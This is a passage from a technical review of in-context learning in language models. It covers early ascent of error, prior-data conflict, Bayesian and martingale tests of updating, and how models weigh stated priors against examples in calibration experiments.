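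The children's task gains on the praise task by a factor of $0.9/0.6 = 1.5$ with each example, but starts 49.5 times behind. It takes the lead when $1.5^n$ exceeds 49.5, that is, when

$$n > \frac{\ln 49.5}{\ln 1.5} = 9.6,$$

so it overtakes at the tenth example. If each example had favoured it by a factor of 9, two would have been enough.

This may explain an apparent disagreement with *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2025), which proves that uncertainty about the type of task vanishes exponentially fast with only a few examples. The odds of the praise task relative to the children's task also shrink exponentially here, but this can take many examples if the true task starts out much less likely and each example distinguishes the tasks only weakly.

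### Evidence from language models

Lin and Lee cite OpenAI's 2020 results for GPT-3. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-3's accuracy was 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. Xie and colleagues also found that, in some settings, small models trained on an artificial dataset did better with no examples than with a few, but they attributed the drop to the distracting structure of the prompt. A model might do worse with one example because one example doesn't make the layout clear, even if the model has identified the right task. The LAMBADA figures don't show whether the drop came from the prompt's structure or from the model identifying the wrong task.

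An example from Lin and Lee shows more directly how a model can pick the wrong task. They gave GPT-3.5 the question "What is the color of apple?" with its Korean translation, followed by the same question about a banana. GPT-3.5 should have translated the second question, but instead answered it in Korean, saying that bananas are yellow. Because the inputs were questions, the prompt resembled a question-answering task. One prompt doesn't show how often such mistakes happen.

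They also ran a larger test on GPT-4, using sums in which every example's answer was one too high. A prompt might contain "48(?)73=122" and "78(?)80=159", then ask for "21(?)33=". A model that retrieves ordinary addition will answer 54, and one that learns the new rule will answer 55.

| Examples | Error rate if ordinary addition is the goal | Error rate if the new rule is the goal |
|---|---|---|
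| 0 | 75.0% | 100.0% |
| 1 | 36.2% | 98.3% |
| 2 | 33.9% | 95.9% |
| 4 | 49.3% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 79.3% | 24.4% |
| 16 | 85.1% | 16.8% |

After two examples, GPT-4 gave the ordinary sum about two thirds of the time, even though both examples contradicted it. By the eighth example, most of its answers followed the new rule. This is good evidence that a capable model can retrieve a familiar task first and learn the actual one later. The error on the new rule fell at every step, so this isn't early ascent. With no examples, GPT-4 often asked for more information and gave no correct answers, so the first example couldn't have increased its error. Lin and Lee didn't report GPT-4's confidence, so we don't know how sure it was of the ordinary sums.

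Lin and Lee also tested random labels on five classification datasets, using GPT-4 and models from the Mistral and Llama 2 families. Sewon Min and colleagues had found in 2022 that random labels did almost as well as true ones with up to 32 examples. Lin and Lee went beyond 32 and found that error began to rise after far fewer examples with random labels than with true ones. They call this "bounded efficacy". Their model predicts that random labels help while the language model is only recognising the task, but do harm once it starts learning from them. This experiment also tested for the change from retrieval to learning, not for an early rise in error.

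### Small transformers and later theory

Early ascent is easier to produce in small models, whose training data researchers can control. Lin and Lee produced it in transformers trained on nonlinear and discrete-token versions of their problem. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) reports it in two-layer transformers trained on Markov chains, random sequences in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and its own table of transition probabilities. After enough training on 32 chains, a model's error on an unfamiliar chain rose and then fell as the model saw more of the sequence.

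According to Park and colleagues, the model in this case combined two methods. It mostly retrieved the training chains that best matched the observed transitions when the sequence was short, and relied more on how often each state had appeared when the sequence was longer.

They also explain why retrieval can get worse with more data. A model that has seen little of a new chain averages over many familiar ones, which is a fairly safe guess. With more data it settles on the closest match, which may be further from the truth than the average was. The average squared distance between two independent random points is twice the average squared distance from either point to the mean of all such points. In two dimensions, one of many familiar points will probably be nearby, but a chain with ten states has 90 free probabilities, so a close match is unlikely. Retrieval can get worse in this way even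 without misleading inputs like those in Lin and Lee's example, as long as the true task is new and the model relies too heavily on a familiar one.

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) supports the idea that both modes can exist in one network. Yan and colleagues trained small transformers on problems such as predicting rolls of biased dice. For familiar tasks, the network's internal state was a weighted average of directions representing the training tasks, and the weights approximated the Bayesian posterior. This is the re-weighting in Lin and Lee's model. For new tasks, the network used directions nearly perpendicular to these, which appeared only if training had covered enough different tasks. In an instruction-tuned language model, similar weights also changed as evidence accumulated, much as a posterior would.

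Whether the error falls again may therefore depend on the training data. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) compares trained models with two ideal Bayesian predictors. The first has a prior over only the training tasks, and the second has a prior over the whole distribution those tasks came from. Because the first can only retrieve training tasks, including wrong ones, it can never learn a new task, and its error on one may not fall again. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) derives how much data each predictor needs.

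Real models also make errors that an ideal predictor doesn't. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) separates mistakes in selecting the task from mistakes due to imperfect training, and Lin and Lee's theorem covers only the first kind. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2024), which studies a simplified transformer, finds settings in which error falls as examples are added and then rises, the reverse of early ascent. An error curve that changes direction therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has retrieved the wrong task.

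### How well this fits the calibration measurements

Lin and Lee's theorem is about squared error, which can rise on a rare task even though an ideal Bayesian predictor stays calibrated over all the tasks in pretraining. Averaged over those tasks, an extra example can't raise the predictor's squared error, because the predictor could always ignore it. In the film case, the children's task has a posterior probability of 0.04 after two examples. If tasks occur as often as the prior assumes, it will be the true task behind 4% of such prompts, so a predictor that is calibrated overall will still make confident mistakes on those prompts.

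Early ascent can therefore raise calibration error on a benchmark only if the benchmark over-represents tasks that were rare in pretraining. To explain the LLaMA-30B measurements, most of the test tasks would have to be rare in this way. This is possible because, as Xie and colleagues note, prompts string together unrelated examples, which makes them improbable as ordinary text whatever their subject.

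Park and colleagues' evidence bears more directly on calibration because they measured the divergence between predicted and true probabilities. But a large divergence doesn't prove miscalibration, because a model that averages over all familiar chains can be calibrated even when its predictions are far from the true probabilities of any one chain.

A bigger problem for this explanation is that accuracy usually rose with the first example in the LLaMA-30B measurements. Retrieving the wrong task should lower accuracy, as happened on LAMBADA. The explanation can still hold if the wrong task often gives the right answer. Suppose that the praise and children's tasks agree on 80% of reviews. After two examples, the model would be right on those 80%, with an average confidence of 0.92 over all reviews. If it could only guess before seeing the examples, it would become more accurate but be overconfident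 by 12 percentage points.

Mistaking one task for another could help explain the overconfidence on Commonsense QA. It doesn't explain the SST-2 result well, because LLaMA-30B was right 93% of the time after one example and was underconfident. A model is also unlikely to mistake a task as familiar as sorting film reviews by sentiment. The timing doesn't fit especially well either, since the measured jump came at the first example, while the wrong cluster in Lin and Lee's calculations kept gaining weight for dozens of examples.

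Early ascent is a form of prior-data conflict when, as in the film example, the true task has a low prior probability, but the check that Evans and Moshonov proposed would be slow to detect it. Suppose now that each of the three tasks predicts every label with a probability of 0.95. If the praise and children's tasks agree on the first two reviews, both labels match the praise task's predictions, so the check gives a $p$ of 1. If one of the first four labels contradicts the praise task, $p$ is 0.07. With two contradictions in eight examples, $p$ falls to 0.02, but by then the children's task has 88% of the posterior weight.

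The conflict in Lin and Lee's two-cluster example is also easy to miss because inputs around $+1$ and the rule $w = +1$ are each common in pretraining, and only their combination is new. Checking the inputs alone or the rule alone would reveal nothing unusual, even though the prompt's task is 40 prior standard deviations from the nearest cluster centre.

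## Do language models weigh prior knowledge and examples as a Bayesian would

The explanations so far treat a language model as a Bayesian learner, often with a flaw such as too narrow a prior or counting examples more than once. That comparison only makes sense if models update in a roughly Bayesian way. Researchers can't inspect a model's prior directly, so they either test for a property that Bayesian updating has under any prior or write the prior into the prompt.

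Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, started from exchangeability, which means that the order of the observations doesn't matter. In symbols, for every reordering $\pi$,

$$p(z_1,\dots,z_n) = p(z_{\pi(1)},\dots,z_{\pi(n)}).$$

A predictor treats data as exchangeable if the order of the data doesn't affect the probability it assigns, so for tosses of one coin, heads-heads-tails must be as probable as tails-heads-heads. A theorem by Bruno de Finetti shows that, under mild conditions, such a predictor makes the same predictions as a Bayesian with some prior over a hidden quantity.

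Exchangeability implies the martingale property, which is easier to test. Imagined further data shouldn't change the prediction on average:

$$p(Z_{n+1}=z \mid z_{1:n}) = p(Z_{n+k}=z \mid z_{1:n}) \quad \text{for every } k \ge 1.$$

Suppose a Bayesian with a uniform prior has seen two heads in three tosses and gives heads a probability of 3/5. An imagined fourth toss would raise the forecast to 4/6 if it came up heads (probability 3/5) and lower it to 3/6 if it came up tails (probability 2/5). The average forecast after the toss is $0.6 \times 0.667 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.6$, the same as before.

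A learner that exaggerates the odds fails this test. If it squares them, 3 to 2 becomes 9 to 4, a probability of 0.692. After an imagined fourth toss, its forecast would be either 0.8 or 0.5. The average of these, weighted by the learner's own probabilities, is 0.708, which is higher than 0.692 even though the learner has seen no new data.

However, passing the test doesn't guarantee calibration. A learner that counts every toss four times passes because it makes the same predictions as a Bayesian with a weaker prior.

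### Drift in imagined data

Falck and colleagues gave Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models the results of 50 tosses of a coin that landed heads 30%, 50% or 70% of the time, and had each model write many possible continuations. In continuations of 25 tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, with GPT-4 the main exception. In continuations of 100 tosses, models left that range more often. When the data were numbers from a normal distribution, all the models except GPT-3.5 clearly departed from Bayesian behavior in the main test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both departed from it on invented patient records that paired a symptom with a disease.

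The researchers also measured how much the continuations varied in what they implied about the coin, an indication of the model's uncertainty. For a Bayesian, this spread shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of observations. The spread shrank more slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had few observations. Mistral and the largest GPT-3 model came closer to the Bayesian rate.

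Falck and colleagues conclude that they have falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. That conclusion is fair if the hypothesis is exact Bayesian inference, but the drift is weaker evidence about confidence in a few-shot prompt. As they point out, small errors accumulate over a long continuation. A 1% chance of error at each toss becomes a 22% chance of at least one error over 25 tosses and 63% over 100, whereas a model given a few-shot prompt usually gives one answer. The main drift tests also began with 50 to 100 observations rather than a few. GPT-3.5's overconfidence in small samples is more relevant to few-shot prompts.

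The transformer architecture allows nearly Bayesian predictions. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, trained small transformers from scratch on regression problems. Some prompts included a "description", a set of numbers that was usually close to the right rule. The networks came close to the best possible predictions when the test problems resembled the training problems, but did worse when the reliability of the descriptions changed. Networks trained only on correct descriptions kept relying on them when one in ten was wrong, and the descriptions made their predictions worse once a prompt had six or more examples. A Bayesian who was certain that every description was correct would make the same mistake.

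A trained transformer's agreement with a Bayesian predictor can also depend on how varied its training tasks were, according to Nguyen and colleagues, who cite 2023 work by Raventós and colleagues.

### Updating with and without reasoning

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) compared the whole probability distribution a model stated with the exact posterior. In their ProteinWorld test, a model has to identify an invented protein as one of eight types from the results of up to six experiments. The prompt contains the prior and all the probabilities needed for the calculation. The researchers measured the difference using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which heavily penalises a model for ruling out a hypothesis too soon. If the correct probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, an answer of 0.5 and 0.5 scores 0.08, but 0.99 and 0.01 scores 0.78.

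All five models that answered directly were far from the exact posterior after a few experiments. The newer ones often identified the most probable option but gave it too much or too little probability, which harms calibration. Three of the models could also reason by writing out intermediate steps before answering, and when they did, their divergence from the exact posterior fell close to zero. In a harder version with no exact formula, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but made up its output. When given access to Python, it ran the simulation and matched the Bayesian reference.

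Filbry and colleagues also asked models for the probabilities of related future events. When they asked in separate conversations, the answers broke basic rules of probability, such as the rule that the probabilities of all possible outcomes sum to one, in more than half of the cases for almost every model and rule. When they asked within one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in 10% of cases and Gemma 4 31B in one case out of 30. The confidence a model gives in response to a single prompt may therefore differ from what it would give in another conversation.

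ProteinWorld is a calculation with stated probabilities, so a model might fail at the arithmetic and still be good at learning from solved examples. The difference between results with and without reasoning still matters for the calibration measurements. Zhang and colleagues read the probabilities of immediate answers, so the results without reasoning are the relevant ones.

### Coin tosses against a stated bias

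Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, tested how language models weigh a prior stated in words against observed coin tosses. They first asked several models to complete sentences such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and measured the token probabilities. All the models favoured heads. The researchers then added a statement that the coin landed on heads a given percentage of the time. This had little effect on the base models, which still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%. Instruction-tuned models did slightly better, especially when the stated chance was 0% or 100%.

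Actual tosses had more influence. For Llama 3.1 8B, as few as three tosses brought the probabilities significantly closer to the coin's true bias, though even 100 didn't make them match it. Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to poor priors and conclude that the updates themselves are broadly Bayesian.

They also found that models gave recent tosses more weight. To test this, they switched the chance of heads from 75% to 25% after 50 tosses and fitted a learner that keeps running counts for heads ($\alpha$) and tails ($\beta$), and shrinks both at every toss:

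$$\alpha \leftarrow \gamma\alpha + [\text{heads}], \qquad \beta \leftarrow \gamma\beta + [\text{tails}].$$

After each toss, the learner multiplies its heads count $\alpha$ and tails count $\beta$ by $\gamma$, then adds 1 to the count for the side that came up. Its predicted chance of heads is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. A $\gamma$ slightly below 1 matched some models almost perfectly, while the ordinary Bayesian value of 1 did not. If $\gamma$ were 0.9, the total count would level off at 10, so the learner's predictions would keep shifting noticeably with new tosses, however many it had seen.

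Such a learner isn't exchangeable, because the order of the tosses changes its forecast. But its forecasts don't drift on average, so it would pass the martingale test for single tosses. The discount would have little effect in a prompt with only a few examples. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the oldest of four tosses still counts for 0.73 of a toss.

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) found a different error in newer models. The researchers showed seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models 100 coin tosses, one per turn of a conversation. After each toss, they recorded the probability each model gave to heads and compared it with the forecast of a Bayesian with a uniform prior. The smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, while the larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 1.

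Overcounting can't explain an overshoot that persists over many tosses. After 75 heads in 100 tosses, the correct forecast is 76/102, or 0.745, and a learner that counts each toss four times gives 0.749. A forecast of 0.95 would have to come from exaggerating the probabilities themselves. If the coin really lands heads 75% of the time, that forecast is overconfident by 20 percentage points, and more tosses won't fix it. This kind of error would fit the tasks on which LLaMA-30B's calibration error was still high at eight examples, though a model may handle coin tosses and multiple-choice questions very differently.

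Samanta and colleagues found a similar gap between inference and prediction in a film-recommendation test. Larger models were better at working out a user's type from past ratings, but they didn't reliably use this to predict the next rating accurately.

### Variable names against contradicting examples

A prior can also come from knowledge that a word in the prompt brings up. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Variable names provide priors*, built 25 tasks from textbook formulas with two inputs. In one, the model is given a beam's width and depth and predicts how far the beam bends. A rectangular beam's bending is inversely proportional to its width and to the cube of its depth, so depth matters much more. In the basic tasks, the two inputs were equal in every example, so only their names could show which input had which role.

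The researchers asked for predictions at unequal inputs and again with the two values exchanged. With $\hat y$ for the prediction and $f$ for the true formula, their relation score is

$$T = \frac{\log\bigl[\hat y(u,v)/\hat y(v,u)\bigr]}{\log\bigl[f(u,v)/f(v,u)\bigr]}.$$

A beam with a width of 100 and a depth of 200 should bend a quarter as much as one with a width of 200 and a depth of 100. A model scores $+1$ if it predicts this ratio, 0 if it predicts equal bending, and $-1$ if it swaps the roles of width and depth.

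The median score for each type of formula was between 0.61 and 0.98 with names, zero without them, and negative when the researchers swapped them. In 12 of the tasks, they then replaced some of the five examples with ones that followed the swapped roles and so contradicted the names.

| | No contradicting examples | Five contradicting examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs named | 0.89 | −0.24 |
| Inputs not named | 0 | −0.86 |

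Ma and colleagues define the weight of the prior as the share of the gap between the unnamed score and $+1$ that the names close. After five contradicting examples, the medians give

$$\frac{-0.24-(-0.86)}{1-(-0.86)} = 0.33,$$

so the names still had a third of the influence. This average conceals large differences. Across models, the prior weight ran from 0.04 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 0.81 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Across tasks it ran from 0.17 to 1.00, and on a task about the strength of soil the predictions followed the names even when all five examples contradicted them.

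In longer prompts with 20 examples, the prior weight fell towards zero as more examples contradicted the names. Ma and colleagues compared this decline with a Bayesian observer who has two hypotheses, the original roles and the swapped ones. If $a$ is the prior log-odds of the original roles and each contradicting example subtracts $b$, the probability of the original roles after $k$ contradicting examples is $1/(1+e^{-(a-kb)})$. The researchers fitted $a$ and $b$ using prompts with up to five contradicting examples, then predicted the prior weights for prompts with 8 to 20. The correlation between predicted and observed weights was at least 0.87 in four of the five models. A goodness-of-fit test didn't reject the Bayesian observer for any model, though the fit was poorest for DeepSeek-V3.2.

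This is good evidence that the influence of prior knowledge declines in a Bayesian way, even though the models answered without reasoning. It doesn't show that they gave each example the right weight, because the researchers chose $b$ to fit the predictions. If we convert the unnamed scores to probabilities, as the observer does, five contradicting examples moved the odds from even to about 13 to 1 in favour of the swapped roles, so each example multiplied the odds by only about 1.7. The examples followed a formula exactly, and a contradicting one differed from the original formula by at least 25%. A Bayesian who knew that there were only two possible formulas and no noise would have needed just one such example, so the models behaved as if the examples were much less reliable than they were.

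### A description worth a known number of examples

Nguyen and colleagues made the correct weights explicit, so they could tell whether a language model relied too much on the prior or on the examples. In their tests, the model estimates an unknown mean from numbers scattered around it with a standard deviation of 60. One prompt lists the numbers 548 and 431 and states that the unknown mean came from a normal distribution with a mean of 510 and a standard deviation of 30.

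The prior sample size is $\kappa = 60^2/30^2 = 4$, so the description should count as much as four examples. The two numbers average 489.5, and the Bayesian reference predicts

$$\frac{4 \times 510 + 2 \times 489.5}{4+2} = 503.$$

With a standard deviation of 10 in the description, $\kappa$ would be 36 and the prediction 509.

Nguyen and colleagues measured how much a model gains from a description by comparing its errors with and without one. A description's effective sample size is the number of extra examples the model would need to predict equally well without it. They tested six models on 200 tasks and took the median of the effective sample sizes with one, two and four examples in the prompt. The table gives the results for $\kappa = 36$.

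| Value of the description, in examples | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian reference | 34.6 | 34.6 |
| GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI) | 10 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 5.8 | 35 |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 2.0 | 35 |
| Qwen3.5 9B (Alibaba) | 5.5 | 34* |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 2.7 | 24* |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | not tested | 28 |

The starred values use the reference's errors without a description for comparison, because those models never predicted as well from examples alone as they did with the description. Every model that answered directly got less than a third of the value that the reference did. With reasoning, GPT-6 Sol, Opus 4.6, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 also came very close to the reference's actual errors. Even with reasoning, the smaller gpt-oss-20b made arithmetic mistakes, and Haiku 5.5 did much worse than the reference when it had only one example.

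A model could score well here by staying close to an accurate description, without using the stated standard deviation. Nguyen and colleagues tested for this by keeping the accurate descriptions but stating a standard deviation of 30, as if $\kappa$ were 4. The reference's value dropped to 13.7. With reasoning, the values for Opus 4.6, GPT-6 Sol and Gemma 4 dropped to between 11 and 14, so these models were using the stated standard deviation.

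### When a second example makes predictions worse

The errors without reasoning follow a pattern much like the one in the calibration measurements. The table gives the root-mean-square error, a typical distance from the true mean, for descriptions with $\kappa = 36$.

| Error without reasoning | One example | Two examples | Four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian reference | 9.5 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
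| GPT-6 Sol | 15.2 | 16.3 | 18.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6 | 18.9 | 18.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 32.6 | 39.1 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 28.5 | 33.6 | 26.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 31.5 | 30.5 | 23.7 |

Four of the five models had larger errors with two examples than with one. Repeating the mean given in the description would have produced an error of about 10, so all five would have done better to ignore the examples. In a larger run on 2,000 tasks, Nguyen and colleagues found the same rise in error in four models and traced it to the models moving their estimates too far towards the examples.

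The weights for OLMo 2 32B, from the Allen Institute for AI, show how this happens. Suppose the model gives the description a weight $w$ and the average of the examples the rest. The two sources have independent errors, so the expected squared error is

$$w^2 \times 10^2 + (1-w)^2 \times \frac{60^2}{n}.$$

The weights below are from the experiment, and the errors are what this formula gives.

| Examples | Correct weight on the description | OLMo's weight | Error with the correct weight | Error with OLMo's weight |
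|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 10 | 19 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 10 | 26 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.34 | 9 | 20 |
| 8 | 0.82 | 0.26 | 9 | 16 |
| 32 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 7 | 9 |

The weight moves to the examples while their average is still very noisy. Later, the average is more accurate, so relying on it does less harm. The error rises and then falls even though the description is correct, so this pattern can occur without a conflict between prior and data.

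However, models do not always overweight examples. The next table gives the weight on the description when the prompt contains one example.

| $\kappa$ of the description | Correct weight | gpt-oss-20b | Phi-4 | OLMo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| 36 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

The relative weight the models give to the description and the examples barely changes with how precise the description is. OLMo treats one example as 0.4 examples when $\kappa$ is 1, as 1.7 when $\kappa$ is 4 and as 15 when $\kappa$ is 36. A learner that consistently overcounted would multiply the number of examples by the same factor at every $\kappa$. OLMo therefore relies too much on a vague description and too little on a precise one.

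Wording can change the weights as much as the numbers do. With $\kappa = 1$ and one example, Gemma 4 12B gave the description a weight of 0.34 when the prompt described a normal distribution and 1.00 when it gave the mean as "about" some value, "give or take" another. Haiku 5.5 mostly repeated the description's mean under this informal wording, even with reasoning. The informal wording doesn't specify a probability distribution, so no single weight is correct. But at $\kappa = 1$ with four examples, Haiku's weight was 0.72, far above the 0.20 implied by reading the phrase as a normal distribution.

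### When the description may be wrong

Underweighting a precise description helps when the description is wrong. In the 2,000-task run, Nguyen and colleagues also gave models descriptions that were unrelated to the task but stated as fact. With four examples, the models' errors ranged from 35 to 64, while the reference, calculated as if the description were true, had an error of 124.

Models that answer directly may doubt what the prompt states, but doubt of this kind can't explain OLMo's behaviour. A Bayesian who gave the $\kappa = 36$ descriptions only an even chance of being right would get a value of 5.7 from them, close to the 5.8 for Opus 4.6. As examples supported the descriptions, this Bayesian's average weight on them would rise, from 0.58 after one example to 0.64 after four. OLMo's weight fell from 0.70 to 0.34 over the same range.

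The researchers then told models explicitly that the description had a 10% chance of being wrong, in which case the mean could be any whole number from 100 to 999 with equal probability. One description in ten was wrong. The correct prior is therefore a robust mixture. If the description gives a mean of 510 and a standard deviation of 10, and the first number is 700, the probability that the description is right falls from 0.90 to 0.29.

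Even rare errors make a precise description much less valuable. A wrong description has a root-mean-square error of about 140 in estimating the true mean, so its average squared error is close to 20,000. If a predictor with two examples relies fully on every description, its average squared error is about 1,870, compared with 1,800 if it used the two examples alone.

| Value of the description when one in ten is wrong | Examples |
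|---|---|
| Bayesian reference | 5.0 |
| Keeps its doubt at 10% whatever the examples show | 0.3 |
| Ignores the warning | −0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning | 5.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol with reasoning | 4.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 with reasoning | 3.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 without reasoning | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol without reasoning | 0.9 |

Nearly all of the description's remaining value comes from detecting when the examples contradict it. GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6 could detect these contradictions almost perfectly with reasoning, but hardly at all without it.

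The models' success depended on the prompt specifying what would be true if the description was wrong. Another version of the prompt gave the description a 50% chance of being wrong and described the mean in that case only as "unknown". Nguyen and colleagues measured how strongly the models' reliance on the description followed the correct posterior probability, with 1 for full agreement and 0 for no response. With reasoning, GPT-6 Sol scored 0.01 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.30, compared with 0.96 and 0.99 when the prompt gave the range of 100 to 999. The vaguer prompt has no unique right answer, because a Bayesian has to assume some distribution for the unknown mean, but no ordinary assumption justifies keeping the doubt about the description fixed. Few-shot prompts rarely spell out the alternatives to the obvious task, so the near-perfect results probably don't carry over to them.

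### From predictions to confidence

The formula and mean-estimation experiments score a single predicted number, and a badly weighted prediction can still come with an accurate estimate of its uncertainty. After two examples, OLMo's weights give an error of about 26. A model with those weights would be calibrated if it reported a standard deviation of 26 for the mean. If it reported 9.7, the correct standard deviation for a Bayesian, its 95% intervals would contain the true mean only 54% of the time.

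As with overcounting, predictions of the next number are less affected. With the same weights and the same misplaced certainty, 95% intervals for the next number would contain it 93% of the time. The weighting errors that Nguyen and colleagues measured could therefore occur with either good or terrible calibration. The earlier overcounting calculation linked weights to calibration only by assuming that the learner's stated precision was also too high.

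In one experiment, Nguyen and colleagues scored the probabilities that models stated. A model had to work out which of 60 rules a company used to sort messages into two folders. It saw a few sorted messages and a note about the rule, then stated the probability that each new message would go into folder A. With two sorted messages and a note that left only two possible rules, GPT-6 Sol without reasoning had a Brier score of 0.130, worse than the Bayesian reference's 0.027. Always answering 0.25, the overall share of messages in folder A, would score about 0.19. With reasoning, GPT-6 Sol and Haiku 5.5 came close to the reference on most versions of the task. The Brier score reflects other errors as well as overconfidence.

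In experiments that compare models' probabilities with a Bayesian reference, direct answers often miss the reference, but not always in the same direction. In the coin tests, the larger models' answers were too extreme and the smaller models' were not extreme enough, while the models in ProteinWorld made both errors. LLaMA-30B was overconfident on some tasks and underconfident on others. This could happen if a model barely changes how it weighs prior knowledge against examples when the strength of the prior changes, but nobody has tested that explanation.

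Gupta and colleagues' coin experiment is probably the closest to the original calibration measurements, because it used base models and read the probabilities of immediate answers. By the third example toss, those probabilities had moved closer to the coin's true bias. But a coin's next toss is random, whereas a film review has a correct label that the model may already recognise, so a model that learns a coin's bias well can still misjudge how often its review labels will be right.

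## Learning the answer format, label bias and example order

A model's confidence can become less reliable after the first example, even if the example doesn't contradict what the model learned in training. The example shows the answer format, and it contains one label but not the others. In some experiments, it also shows how to write out the reasoning. Each of these can change the measured calibration error.

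### Which words count as answers

When the expected answer is a single topic word, a model given no examples may be uncertain whether to reply with a word or a sentence. Zhang and colleagues tracked this uncertainty in LLaMA-30B by measuring entropy, which rises as the model spreads its probability more widely.

| LLaMA-30B | 0 examples | 1 example | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
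| AGNews (4 labels), entropy | 3.92 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| AGNews, confidence | 0.214 | 0.821 | 0.819 | 0.865 |
| CB (3 labels), entropy | 3.86 | 1.27 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| CB, confidence | 0.193 | 0.566 | 0.629 | 0.577 |
| DBpedia (14 labels), entropy | 4.11 | 1.44 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| DBpedia, confidence | 0.078 | 0.578 | 0.705 | 0.671 |

A model that spreads its probability evenly over $K$ words has an entropy of $\ln K$, so a model that gave probability only to the four AGNews labels would have an entropy of at most 1.39. An entropy of 3.92 is equivalent to a choice among about 50 equally likely words. One example reduces this to the equivalent of about two words, and later examples change it much less. Confidence rises to 0.821, close to the model's accuracy of 0.830.

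The published ECEs for CB, where the model judges whether a claim is true, false or neither, must come from different confidences than these. ECE is never smaller than the gap between accuracy and average confidence. In the zero-shot test, accuracy was 0.500 and average confidence 0.193, a gap of 0.307, but the published ECE is 0.069. With eight examples, the gap is 0.219 and the published ECE is 0.181. The researchers may have calculated ECE after rescaling the confidences so that the labels' probabilities summed to one. If they did this for every task, the probability that the model gave to words other than the labels can't explain any of the changes in ECE.

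He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, split the probability of an answer into two factors:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}, \text{format}) \times P(\text{format} \mid \text{question}).$$

The last factor is the probability that the model replies in the expected format. An example can raise this probability without changing the relative probabilities of the answers.

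He and colleagues tested Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, with zero and five examples. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the base models without examples put little probability on the option letters and were underconfident. Five examples made them much better calibrated. The researchers then wrote the options as "(A)" instead of "A" and measured the letter's probability after the opening bracket, when the answer format was already fixed. This clearly reduced the difference in ECE between zero and five examples, so much of the improvement had come from learning the format.

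This explains a fall in calibration error, as on AGNews, more easily than a rise. But it can also cause a rise if the model was already overconfident in its choice between the labels and the low total probability on them offset this. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and its average confidence would be 0.80 if its probabilities were rescaled to sum to 1 over the labels. With no examples, it puts a quarter of its probability on other words, so its measured confidence is $0.75 \times 0.80 = 0.60$, and it looks calibrated. If adding one example moves all of that probability to the labels, the measured confidence becomes 0.80 and the calibration error 0.20, even though the relative probabilities of the labels haven't changed.

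An example can teach a model which answers are permitted without making it much more accurate. In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues tested six models with up to eight examples. A single example that listed the options sharply raised the total probability of the permitted answers, except in the strongest models, which already put most of their probability on those answers. Accuracy stayed fairly stable. On MMLU, showing a model the options without the question raised their total probability from about zero to 67% on average. Adding the question raised it by only another 3 percentage points, but raised accuracy by 12 percentage points. When a prompt doesn't list the options, synonyms such as "computer" and "PC" compete for probability, as Holtzman, West and colleagues point out in *Surface Form Competition*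 (2021).

Rescaling the label probabilities to sum to one would test this explanation. The jump in calibration error should disappear if it comes from the format, but remain if it comes from a conflict between prior and data, because a conflict changes the labels' probabilities relative to each other. Dhar and colleagues did rescale, and Phi-4-mini still had an average ECE of 0.257 with random examples. That error can't come from probability on other words, but all their prompts had several examples, so their results don't show what happens when the first example is added.

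### Examples that add an explanation

On the news and film-review tasks, Zhang and colleagues had the model give a label straight away. On the reasoning tasks, each solved example included a written explanation, and the model wrote its own before answering. Without examples, presumably nothing showed the model that it should write an explanation first. The first example may therefore have changed how the model reached its answers, which makes the zero-shot and one-shot results hard to compare. LLaMA-30B's ECE rose with the first example on six tasks, three of which were reasoning tasks.

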